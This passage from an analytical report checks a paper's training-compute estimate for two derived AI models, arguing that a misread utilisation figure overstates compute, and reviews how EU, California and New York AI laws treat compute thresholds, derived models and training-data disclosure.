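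The guidelines also allow the six-operations rule. Chen and colleagues describe it as a cross-check but don't report its result. For one pass through the data, the rule gives about 2.0 × 10²² operations, and the hardware estimate is about 12 times as high. Chen and colleagues' plot of the training loss marks a second pass, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 6. Some training software also repeats part of the calculation to save memory, but this usually adds only about a third to the total.

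The most likely explanation is the utilisation figure. Common monitoring tools report the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, but the formula needs the number of useful operations as a share of the theoretical maximum. A chip that mostly moves data can be busy 85 per cent of the time and still achieve a small fraction of its peak speed. Chen and colleagues took the 85 per cent from measurements on the smaller model but don't explain what they measured.

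The token count implies that the chips achieved only about 7 per cent of their peak during one pass, or 14 per cent if there were two. At 85 per cent, they could have processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in the same time, not 200 billion. Such low efficiency is plausible because the model has many experts spread across different chips, and the team divided each 8,192-token sequence among 16 chips. Each chip therefore worked on only 512 tokens of a sequence and often had to exchange data with the others.

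The gap is even larger for the smaller model. If it also trained on 200 billion tokens, one pass needed about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, compared with the reported 8.3 × 10²². This implies a utilisation of less than 4 per cent, although the 85 per cent figure came from this same model.

Replacing only the midtraining figures with estimates for one pass would reduce total compute to about 2.3 × 10²³ for the larger model and 8.3 × 10²² for the smaller one. The smaller model would then use about 13 per cent as much compute as the model it was built on, rather than 26 per cent, and would no longer be close to the one-third criterion.

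The correction could also matter under the fixed limit. The utilisation figures for reinforcement learning, 35 and 56 per cent, also come from the smaller model and may have the same problem. The larger model would almost certainly stay over the limit of 3.3 × 10²² operations, because it would exceed it at any average utilisation above about 5 per cent. The smaller model would need an average of about 12 per cent. If its true average was lower, the correction would put it under the limit and change the legal result.

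Under the guidelines, estimates should have an error of no more than about 30 per cent, and this gap is well over that limit. It could also mislead another institution that uses the report to plan a budget. An institution that calculated 2.0 × 10²² operations and assumed 85 per cent utilisation would set aside about 3,000 chip-hours for midtraining, whereas Thomson's midtraining took more than 36,000.

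### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A derived model can therefore qualify as a frontier model mainly because of the compute used to train the model it was built on.

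The definition of a frontier developer is narrower, covering only a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A company that added a little training to another developer's very large model would probably not meet this definition, although the two provisions could be read otherwise. Frontier developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

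The two main cases appear to fall below California's threshold even if the starting model's compute counts in full. The larger Thomson and its original would together come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For Composer 2, Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 and K2.5 on 30 trillion or so tokens in total, which required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵. Composer 2.5, with 15 per cent of its compute from the base, would have taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Both of these rough estimates are above the EU's level for presumed systemic risk, so Cursor would need a more exact count in Europe.

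New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version passed in June 2025 covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, so the law could have applied to a developer who copied a large model's behaviour without using its weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect in January 2027, and developers will need to check the amended definitions, especially if they use distillation.

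Another California law, AB 2013, may affect more developers of derived models because it has no compute threshold. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. It also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning it. A company that builds on Qwen or Kimi usually can't describe the trillions of tokens used to train the original model, only the data it added.
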